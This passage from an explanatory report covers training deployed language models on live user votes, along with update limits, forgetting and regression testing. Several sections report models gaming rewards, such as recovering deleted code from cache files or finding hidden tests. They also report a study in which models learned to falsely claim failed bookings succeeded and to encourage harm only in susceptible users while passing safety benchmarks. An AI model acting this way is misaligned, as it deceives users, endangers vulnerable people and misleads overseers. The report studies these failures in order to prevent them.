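Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat alerts the developers to a flaw.

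Composer's own shortcuts only weakly support this. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but their reactions could not correct the model while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor discovered the problem with the questions through its own monitoring. In both cases, the reward did not reflect something that users probably minded.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild deleted features. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct code it needed. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit that continued throughout a training run and led to 305 fixes across 114 collections of simulated tasks. Some of those tasks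 had revealed the names of hidden tests, and others had left the solution where the model could find it.

Real users have a clear advantage over a simulation. Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and then tries tricks it would not use in production. Users may also object to faults that no test designer thought of. However, they have to receive the bad answers first, whereas a failed simulation wastes only computing time.

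The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. Users can only object to what they notice. They will notice when an agent keeps asking questions, but perhaps not when it writes insecure code or falsely reports that a booking went through. Live feedback is therefore better at catching shortcuts that annoy users than shortcuts that please them.

Even a minor shortcut that a model learns may be worth fixing early. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat in real coding environments also became more likely to commit sabotage and fake good behavior.

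### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied shortcuts that please users. They used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter model over several rounds on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests.

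In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them.

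Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users susceptible. Each conversation began with background about the user. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe those users as gullible.

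The average reward would hardly reveal this. Suppose most users give sound advice an average reward of 0.5 and harmful encouragement −1, while susceptible users give sound advice −0.5 and encouragement 1. The averages are:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.48
- encouragement for everyone: −0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

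Targeting scores highest, but only by 0.03. A company might see that as a small, welcome improvement, even though every susceptible user now gets harmful advice. Reputation weights and account limits would not help, because each of these users might cast a single, sincere vote.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was adding general safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without those examples, the benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on these benchmarks as the original.

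The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed many of these subtler cases. In the therapy setting it caught most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. Counting the removed conversations as bad examples, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls, was not clearly better than discarding them. A filter has to judge whether advice is manipulative, while a program can tell for certain that a tool call is invalid.

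All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some of them rewarded harm more readily than most people would. Williams and colleagues decided against testing real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they found similar behavior in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They recommend inspecting conversations from the model's own training traffic, because a benchmark may not include the kind of user who triggers the harm. A small random sample can also miss rare cases, so the company would do better to start with the users whose ratings rose most after an update.

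Since then, a milder form of the problem has reached real users through the GPT-4o update, which flattered them. Researchers have also studied its causes and how to measure it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which preference data bias the reward toward agreement and the model learns to agree more. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misalignment in models that compete for an audience.

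*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed, including some decisions with real stakes. If a company that learns from feedback filters for known tactics, it may miss a model that changes people's decisions in some other way. The experiments tested how models influence people, not whether training on people's votes makes that influence worse.

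Personalization could make targeting easier. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to grow if a developer trains separate weights for each user, since one person's votes could then teach the model harmful behavior that nobody else sees. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but concedes that a model which knows someone's values and vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them. It also warns that such a model might gradually change what the person wants. The person would then vote in approval of the change, so the company could not use those votes to detect it.

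## Limiting how far each update moves the model

Caps, filters and better rewards keep much bad feedback out of training, but some always gets through. The company can reduce the damage by restricting what an update may change and how far. These limits also slow down good changes, so they should be tighter when the feedback is less reliable. (The support assistant's numbers are again invented.)

### Memory, adapters or all the weights

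The most cautious option leaves the weights alone and stores lessons in a searchable memory outside the model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. An agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes in a database. It attempted every task four times under one of these conditions:

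- **Baseline:** the agent could search the documents but remembered nothing between attempts.
- **Experience:** after each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule for similar situations, or a warning if it had failed.
- **Instruction:** after a failure, the agent also saw the correct actions before writing its rule.

| Model | Condition | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
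|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Baseline | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Experience | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Baseline | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 |

With instruction, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, compared with 5 with experience. All three conditions started at about the same level, with 5 to 9 tasks solved on the first attempt, and the number had reached 23 with instruction by the fourth. Because the starting levels were similar, the improvement came from the memory.

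Memory helps most when the model lacks a piece of information. If the assistant gives the wrong refund deadline, staff can add a rule the same day, read it, and delete it if it's wrong. But the model still has to find the rule and follow it. Mistral Large never solved 65 of the tasks, even though it saw the correct actions after each failure. The model can also apply a rule to a similar-looking situation where it doesn't fit. Of the 13 tasks that the baseline solved, the agent with instruction solved only 10, although chance could explain that difference.

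The feedback in this study was always correct, and the agent repeated the same tasks. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that built the memory system, ran each condition once and did not test new types of task. With real customers, the memory could fill up with rules from failed attempts, because some people politely thank the agent even when it fails.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to robots in *Dejavu*. They first trained a small network to adjust a frozen model's movements by comparing them with past attempts. After deployment, the store of successful runs grew but no weights changed. The robots succeeded more often than with the frozen model alone.

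The next option is to freeze the model and train only an adapter. A typical weight matrix in a language model is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. A common kind of adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, to the original matrix. The company trains only about 131,000 weights, or 0.8 percent as many, and can undo the update by removing the adapter. Training all the weights allows the largest changes but carries the greatest risk to the model's other skills.

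### Step size, batch size and clipping

The learning rate, η, sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to reinforcement learning on a few processors, recommends between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a 14-billion-parameter model. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, small models collapsed by about step 30 and kept giving much the same answers. But *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for smaller ones. A published value is therefore only a starting point for the company's own tests.

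Steps can also be too small. Many developers store weights in a format with only two or three significant digits, so a tiny change may disappear in rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this rounding explained why reinforcement learning had seemed to leave most weights untouched.

Larger batches make each step more reliable. Suppose 60 percent of votes on plain answers are positive. In a batch of 50 such votes, negative votes outnumber positive ones about 6 percent of the time, and the step goes the wrong way. In a batch of 200, this happens about 0.2 percent of the time.

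However, larger batches also mean fewer steps. A day's 4,000 votes give 80 steps with batches of 50 and 20 with batches of 200. If η stays the same, the larger batches move the model about a quarter as far in total, and the random part of the movement shrinks by the same factor, so the direction of the whole update is about equally reliable in both cases. The company needs more votes to make it more reliable. This calculation assumes small, simple gradient steps, but common training software also rescales each step, which changes the exact figures.

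Clipping limits how much the model can learn from one batch. For each token, the software divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. With a clipping width of 0.2, there is no extra reward for making a good answer more likely once this ratio passes 1.2, or for making a bad answer less likely once it falls below 0.8. If a whole answer were a single choice with a probability of 30 percent, a thumbs-up could raise that to 36 percent and a thumbs-down could lower it to 24. Some developers use a larger width for increases, such as 0.28, so that unusual wordings can become more common.

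Clipping only loosely limits how far the model moves. All answers share the same weights, so votes on other answers can push an answer's ratio past the boundary. Clipping also has no effect on the first step after the model writes its answers, when every ratio is still 1. The ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so increases can compound. An answer whose probability rises by the full 20 percent ten times in a row goes from 10 percent to 62 percent.

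### The KL penalty

A KL penalty limits the total distance from a reference model. Training maximizes:

average reward − β × KL divergence of the new model from the reference

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says that a large penalty weight β strongly discourages drift, while a small one lets training pursue the reward more aggressively. In practice, the software usually applies the reward at the end of the answer and spreads the penalty over the tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for a token as about β times the difference between its log probability in the new model and in the reference. Doubling a token's probability therefore adds a penalty of about 0.69 × β.

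If training could find the best possible answer probabilities, they would be:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the better one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. With β = 1, the updated model gives the better answer exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as often as the other, or 73 percent of the time. The updated model's average reward is 0.73 and its penalty is 0.11, for a score of 0.62. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.5, and always giving the better answer would score 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

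With β = 0.1, the better answer becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so the model gives it nearly 100 percent of the time. If the reference model gave the better answer only 1 percent of the time, that would rise to 99.6 percent with β = 0.1, but only to 2.7 percent with β = 1.

The strength of the penalty depends on how large β is relative to the rewards. If the company switches from rewards of 0 and 1 to rewards of 0 and 10 without changing β, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the rewards. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001, and Chen and colleagues used 0.05, but neither figure is very informative without the scale of the rewards.

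The penalty also holds back good changes, so whether it helps depends on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school math problems. One reward came from a rule that checked the answer, and the other from a language model acting as a judge. The judge knew the right answer but was easier to fool. These are the shares of test problems that the models solved:

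| Model size and reward | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When training used the reliable rule, the KL penalty didn't help, and it made the smaller model worse. When training used the judge, the larger model was nearly useless without a limit, but it kept much of its gain with the penalty. Customers' votes are more like the judge than the rule.

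Gradient regularization penalizes settings of the weights where a small change would alter the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that high rewards at such settings are often errors, such as a judge giving top marks for odd formatting. They warn that their method could favor a broad error over a narrow one. Rewarding flattery might be such a broad error, because many different flattering answers can earn an undeserved thumbs-up.

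### A reference model that moves

A company that frequently updates its model must choose which version to use as the reference. In the original form of proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, the reference is usually the previous version. Developers who train on human preferences almost always use a fixed initial model instead, according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025).

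Using the previous version as the reference removes the limit on total drift. The first update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). If the company then makes the new version the reference and trains on the same reward, the second update multiplies the probability by the same factor again. After ten updates the factor is exp(10 × reward/β), so ten updates at β = 1 produce the same model as one update at β = 0.1.

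A compromise is to move the reference slowly. Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints in CharacterFlywheel. Suppose the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the new version after each update. For the two answers above, with β = 1, the better one's share would be:

| Updates | Fixed reference | Reference moves a tenth of the way | Reference reset every time |
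|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 73% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 73% | 87% | 99.995% |

The middle column assumes that averaging the weights also averages the log-odds, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, the slow reference takes 91 updates to drift as far as ten full resets, so it delays the drift but does not prevent it.

Drift is welcome if the reward is right, but a small bias in the reward compounds over repeated updates, as it did with the chatty drafts. If customers' votes give chatty answers an undeserved advantage of 0.2, 20 updates with resets at β = 1 raise their share from 50 to 98 percent. The KL divergence between successive versions eventually shrinks towards zero, so a company that watches only this figure might think the model is settling safely. It should also measure the distance from a fixed old checkpoint.

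Resets can still work well in practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the true judge to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Resetting the reference model during training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Resets also improved two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the last. Lowering β with a fixed reference model never did as well, although the formula implies that some lower β should. The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training stops earlier, and its result depends on the path it takes. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on general instructions, resets did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty. None of these experiments covered months of updates on users' votes.

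Starting every update from the same original model and retraining it on all the useful data so far also stops drift from building up in the weights. This takes more computing time, and a bias in the stored votes still carries over.

### Votes and conversations from older versions

Limiting how far an update moves the model doesn't help if the update moves it in the wrong direction. Training on old votes can do this even when every customer voted honestly. Suppose the assistant used to describe the wrong cancellation menu in 30 percent of its answers, and the last update reduced this to 2 percent. If the company trains on the old votes again, the update penalizes the mistake 15 times as often as the current model makes it.

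The extra penalties suppress a mistake that has almost gone, but they also affect other answers. When training lowers one answer's probability, the total probability of the others has to rise. In the simplest case, a gradient step raises the model's scores for the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most common one gains most. Complaints about the old menu could therefore make the assistant more likely to give its current most common answer, even if that answer has a different fault. Propensity weights can correct for the change in frequency, but they become unreliable for long answers.

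To test a subtler kind of staleness, Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversations from the latest version's traffic and the other on conversations from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent conversations produced 10.6 percent more engagement depth, which measures how much active users do, and 1.6 percent more breadth, which measures how regularly people use the characters.

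Both models wrote fresh replies during training, so the replies were on-policy and only the conversations leading up to them differed. An older conversation contains the old version's messages, and the user might have written something different to the new version. The result suggests that a company should refresh the conversations it trains on as well as the replies. However, the paper does not report how old the earlier conversations were, and the users' interests may also have changed since then.

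Reward models also become outdated. The team's reward model of September 23, 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5 percent of comparisons from its newest batch of data, but in only 57.2 percent of those from October 18, where guessing would give 50 percent. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on the October comparisons to 72.1 percent and left accuracy on the earlier batch almost unchanged at 71.5 percent. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data probably helped preserve what the reward model had learned from them.

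The company could use recent votes to change the model's behavior and keep older examples to check and preserve its skills. It shouldn't rely on today's votes alone, because a small sample brings back random error.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The same weights handle refunds, passwords and everything else, so training on one topic can damage performance on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic puzzles by imitating a larger model's answers, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Its win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6 percent to zero. When the same model learned the puzzles by reinforcement learning instead, its win rate was 42.0 percent.

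Shenfeld and colleagues studied this difference by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions or tool use. The versions trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, kept nearly all of their performance on six other benchmarks. Supervised versions that did as well on the new task lost much more.

The explanation, which gives the paper its title, is that reinforcement learning tends to find the successful behavior closest to the original model. Suppose the assistant answers cancellation questions correctly in plain prose 60 percent of the time, correctly in a list 30 percent of the time, and wrongly 10 percent of the time. Rewarding correct answers can remove the wrong ones and leave prose and lists in the same proportion, at 67 and 33 percent. The KL divergence from the old model is 0.11. If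 staff write example answers that are all lists, supervised training moves the assistant towards 100 percent lists. At 100 percent, its answers are also all correct, but the divergence is 1.20.

To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in this forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. When they chose the supervised labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

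Other experiments support the main finding but cast doubt on KL divergence as the explanation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more old skills than the supervised version, although it had moved further from the original in KL divergence. It also kept about 68 percent of the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on, compared with 52 percent after supervised training. But the study covered only one 3-billion-parameter model, and its reinforcement learning started from the supervised version, which may explain the greater distance.

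Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both found that models forgot less mainly because they trained on their own current answers. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen et al.'s comparisons. Supervised training still caused severe forgetting when the model wrote its answers only once, at the start, but there was little or no forgetting when it wrote new answers before each pass through the data. A company that trains on the previous day's votes may therefore get much of the benefit, although neither paper tested training on logged votes.

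Supervised training sometimes does well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from one Qwen model to train another Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more than the Qwen model, probably because the demonstrations were less like its own answers. On one difficult science test outside the training material, the supervised Qwen model beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

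Reinforcement learning can also cause serious forgetting. When Verma used it to train all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, the model's score on hard competition problems fell from 45.8 to 22.2 percent when it reasoned at length. Its score on easier math problems, the usual test, rose by 2 points, which would have hidden the loss. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behavior was far from anything the model already did. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) adds that supervised training can overwrite what a model learned through reinforcement learning because it changes the weights much more, and that the reverse might happen if reinforcement learning made the larger changes.

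This is a reason for the support company to be careful with corrections written by staff. It could instead have the assistant write several answers, ask staff which are right, and train on those. But staying close to the old model does not correct a biased reward. If votes favor flattery, reinforcement learning may teach the assistant whichever flattering behavior is closest to what it already does.

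### Replay, adapters and averaging

Replay means mixing examples of old skills into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that supervised training on new data alone eventually eliminates the old behavior, even when the trained model has enough capacity for both old and new behavior. In the same analysis, including some old data prevents this loss.

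The mixture should cover all the skills the model needs, including those customers rarely use. Suppose 90 percent of customers ask about parcels, 9 percent about refunds and 1 percent about locked accounts. If the company picks 1,000 old examples at random, only about 10 will concern locked accounts. Equal shares would give each topic about 333. But if the company has only 50 good examples about locked accounts, each would appear almost seven times, and the model might memorize them. A number between 10 and 333 would be safer until staff have collected more. Staff also need to remove outdated examples, such as an answer that gives last year's refund deadline.

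Nie and colleagues balance their recent data in a similar way. No character may supply more than 3 percent of the sampled conversations, and at least 10 percent must be first messages. They also mix in the data Meta used to train the original Llama 3.1 model. By version 7, the score on a hard math test had still fallen from 68.0 to 50.5 percent, and the score on a programming test from 86.0 to 66.6. The team may have accepted these losses because its characters are meant for conversation.

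Training an adapter instead of changing all the weights is another possible safeguard. In Verma's tests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.7 percent on the competition problems, slightly above its original 45.8. But the adapter run lasted half as many steps as the run that changed all the weights, so comparing the two favors the adapter. Some small models also got worse after weeks of nightly training, and adapters did not prevent this.

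Weight averaging keeps only part of an update:

released weights = old weights + 0.5 × (new weights − old weights)

With an adapter, the company can average the old and new weights by halving the adapter's contribution. Halving the change in the weights does not necessarily halve the change in behavior, so the averaged model needs its own tests. Averaging can also weaken a correction that the company wanted to keep in full.

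A slowly moving reference helps only with the questions on which the company calculates the KL penalty. If an update contains no questions about passwords, the penalty does not directly limit changes to the model's answers about them. The company can add password questions that have no votes and apply only the penalty to them.

### Which setting to change first

Nie and colleagues limit each update's win rate over the previous version as well as the update's size. The failed version 12 won far more of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic than on internal test conversations, where its win rate was only 43.7 percent. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60 percent and avoids going above 65. The three later versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again, although one failure is weak evidence for an exact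 threshold.

Verma advises changing one setting per training run, since otherwise nobody can tell which change helped. The table combines advice from Verma's guide with the mechanisms above. It lists first things to try, and its diagnoses are uncertain.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change first |
|---|---|---|
| One fact or policy is wrong | Missing or outdated information | Correct the memory and leave the weights alone |
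| The assistant swings to the opposite fault after every update | Each update overreacts | Lower the learning rate |
| It drifts one way for several updates, then back | Votes are about older versions | Train only on votes for the current version |
| Answers become nearly identical early in training | Steps are too large | Lower the learning rate |
| A long training run goes well, then becomes unstable | The learning rate stays at its peak | Lower it gradually during the run |
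| The proxy reward rises while the true outcome falls | The model is exploiting the reward | Fix the reward, then raise β or stop earlier |
| Every update looks small, but the model is far from the original | The reference moves too fast | Fix the reference or slow it down |
| The new skill improves while others get worse | Forgetting | Add replay for the skills that suffered |
| Replay does not stop the losses | The update changes too much of the model | Train an adapter instead of all the weights |
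| Almost nothing changes | Steps are too small, β is too high, or all answers get the same reward | Check that rewards differ, then lower β or raise the learning rate |

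## Testing a new version against the old one before release

Small steps and a KL penalty make a bad update less likely, but the company still has to test a checkpoint before customers rely on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it puts the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions of the support assistant. The old version answers 900 correctly and the new one 905, a small overall improvement. But the new version fixes 45 of the old version's failures and breaks 40 answers that used to be right.

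### What the average hides

Both versions pass 860 of the 1,000 cases and both fail 55, so only the other 85 help to decide which version is better. The new version fixes 45 of these and breaks 40. If the versions were equally good, each of the 85 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and 45 or more fixes would occur by chance about one time in three. This calculation is a form of McNemar's test. The standard error of the difference is about √85 / 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.3.

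Comparing the versions on the same questions makes the test more sensitive. If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, it would estimate the chance error at 1.3 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that ignoring the pairing typically makes the error look about 2.2 times as large as it is, so real damage can be mistaken for chance. With about 20,000 cases, their paired test detected a drop of 0.3 points.

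The 40 broken answers may have a common cause, so someone needs to read them even though the totals are nearly equal. Suppose 50 of the test cases concern locked accounts, and the old version passed 45 of them. If 20 of the 40 breaks are in this group and none of the fixes are, success on locked accounts has fallen from 90 to 50 percent. A single break can also outweigh all 45 fixes, for example if it reveals another customer's address and the fixes only make explanations clearer.

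Some breaks would occur even if the model had not changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model a second time, 1.3 percent of its results changed, and with different software or hardware up to 2.8 percent did. They had turned off random sampling, but small rounding differences can still change an answer. On 1,000 questions, that would be 13 to 28 changes, about half of them for the worse. The company can measure its own background rate by testing the old version twice, and can rerun each broken case several times to see whether the failure persists.

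### Research on negative flips

Yan and colleagues called such breaks negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers. Their negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, which is 4 percent for the support assistant. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculated the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. For the support assistant, this is 40 out of 95, or 42 percent. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended Yan and colleagues' work to language tasks and found negative flips after even the slightest changes to training.

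Regressions are common in recent language models too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on one programming test, where the older releases had solved 43 to 125 problems, each new release failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 percent. Sheng and Lu took one answer per model, so some of these failures may be noise.

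The company could do less testing if it could predict where the flips will be. On multiple-choice questions, they tended to occur where the old model had low confidence in its answer. On the programming test, the old model's confidence predicted them little better than chance, and no other signal worked in every setting. Testing only the questions on which the old model had low confidence would therefore miss many regressions. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net gain, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

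*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better overall, which is usual when a company updates often. It reduced them with an adapter trained for compatibility with the old model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averaged the old and new weights of text classifiers, which cut negative flips by up to a factor of three and kept the accuracy gain. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses flips caused by preference training.

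A developer can also limit the flips directly. A model that learns to decline unanswerable questions may also stop answering questions it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits this loss by counting the correct answers lost on separate test images and using that count to set the threshold for declining.

Some flips inside a system never reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the search component of a question-answering system. In one comparison, the new component missed relevant passages for 143 questions where the old one had found them, but only 24 of these led to a newly wrong answer. The system had already answered most of the others wrongly. If the support company changes how the assistant searches its memory, it should test the final answers as well as the search results.

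### Failing to find harm is not enough

Releasing an update unless the test finds a statistically significant loss is a flawed rule, because a smaller test makes it easier to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an update that loses 20 points when the developer permits a loss of 5. If the test measures the loss with a standard error of 10 points, the rule releases the update 56 percent of the time.

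The safer rule is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the permitted limit. The developer subtracts a margin for chance from the measured change and releases the update only if this pessimistic estimate is within the limit. This rule releases the same bad update less than 0.1 percent of the time. For the support assistant, the pessimistic estimate is 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.92, a loss of 1.0 points. The update passes if the company permits a loss of 2 points but fails if it permits only 0.5.

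The safer rule needs a lot of data. If the two versions are equally good and differ on 8.5 percent of cases, the company needs about 1,300 cases for an 80 percent chance of showing that any loss is below 2 percentage points. To show that any loss is below 0.5 points with the same probability, it needs about 21,000. In a small digit-recognition experiment, Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejected every update, including one that raised average accuracy, because the test sets were too small.

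*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by having people check only cases where the two versions disagree. In the tests that needed checking, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for checking cases at random. If the versions disagree on less than 0.5 percent of cases, the new one can't be more than 0.5 points worse, and no one has to check any cases. The guarantee covers outputs such as categories, where two identical outputs get identical scores, but not free text that someone has to judge. The support company could use the method for the assistant's actions, such as canceling an order or transferring a call, but not for the wording of its answers.

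Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping test questions whose results never change. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions, and 5,604 gave the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two compressed versions of the model produced. The missing flips are a concern because they include failures in skills that had been completely reliable until the model changed, so cases where a failure would do serious harm should stay in the test however reliably the old version passes them.

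Choosing among several candidates adds another error. Suppose the company trains ten checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the old version and keeps the one with the best score. If the chance errors in their scores are independent and about 0.9 points each, the winner will appear to have gained 1.4 points on average. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured the consequences for small models that make predictions from tables of data. When updates were accepted for any gain on the data used to choose them, 12.5 to 25.6 percent of those accepted were no better on new data. Among those with an apparent gain of 0.5 points or less, like the support assistant's, the share was 38 to 64 percent. The overall share fell to 1.7 percent or less when each update was judged on data not used to choose it and its gain had to exceed a margin for chance.

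### What to put in the test

A test of 1,000 typical questions mostly measures typical answers. The company needs several kinds of case, and different rules for acting on them.

| Part of the test | Example for the support assistant | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases | The same 1,000 questions for every release | Slow decline over many updates |
| Fresh cases | A random sample of last week's conversations | Faults on new products, tuning to the fixed cases |
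| Past failures | The wrong cancellation menu, in new wording | Old faults that return |
| Rare cases with serious consequences | Requests for another customer's address | Harm too rare to affect an average |
| Behavior the feedback does not reward | Length, apologies, questions asked, transfers to staff | Shortcuts that raise the reward |
| Judges not used in training | Order records, staff, a separate model | Errors that the reward model shares |

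Fixed test cases make scores comparable over time, but staff have to correct them when the facts change. If the refund deadline moves from 30 to 14 days, an outdated answer key will count the correct answer as wrong. The cases also become less reliable with repeated use, because engineers keep the changes that raise the score. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, describe the extreme case of a system that gives the right result on every stored test case and the wrong one on everything else.

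One protection is to tell the engineers only whether an update passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, point out that even this reveals information, since the next update depends on which earlier ones passed. Ten successive updates could involve any of 1,023 different tests, depending on the results. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by 1,023, which makes it very hard for a good update to pass. Feng and colleagues propose less wasteful methods that carry forward the unused error allowance after an approval and account for how similar successive versions are.

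Fresh cases avoid this problem if nobody has trained on them. The company should run both versions on the same cases, because a lower score for the new version may only mean that last week's questions were harder. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) counts negative flips on older data separately from those on current and future data, to distinguish forgetting from failure to handle something new.

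Testing for rare harms requires many cases. If the assistant handles 300 requests for another customer's address without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Staff should write these cases, because a random sample would contain hardly any, and a person should read every failure.

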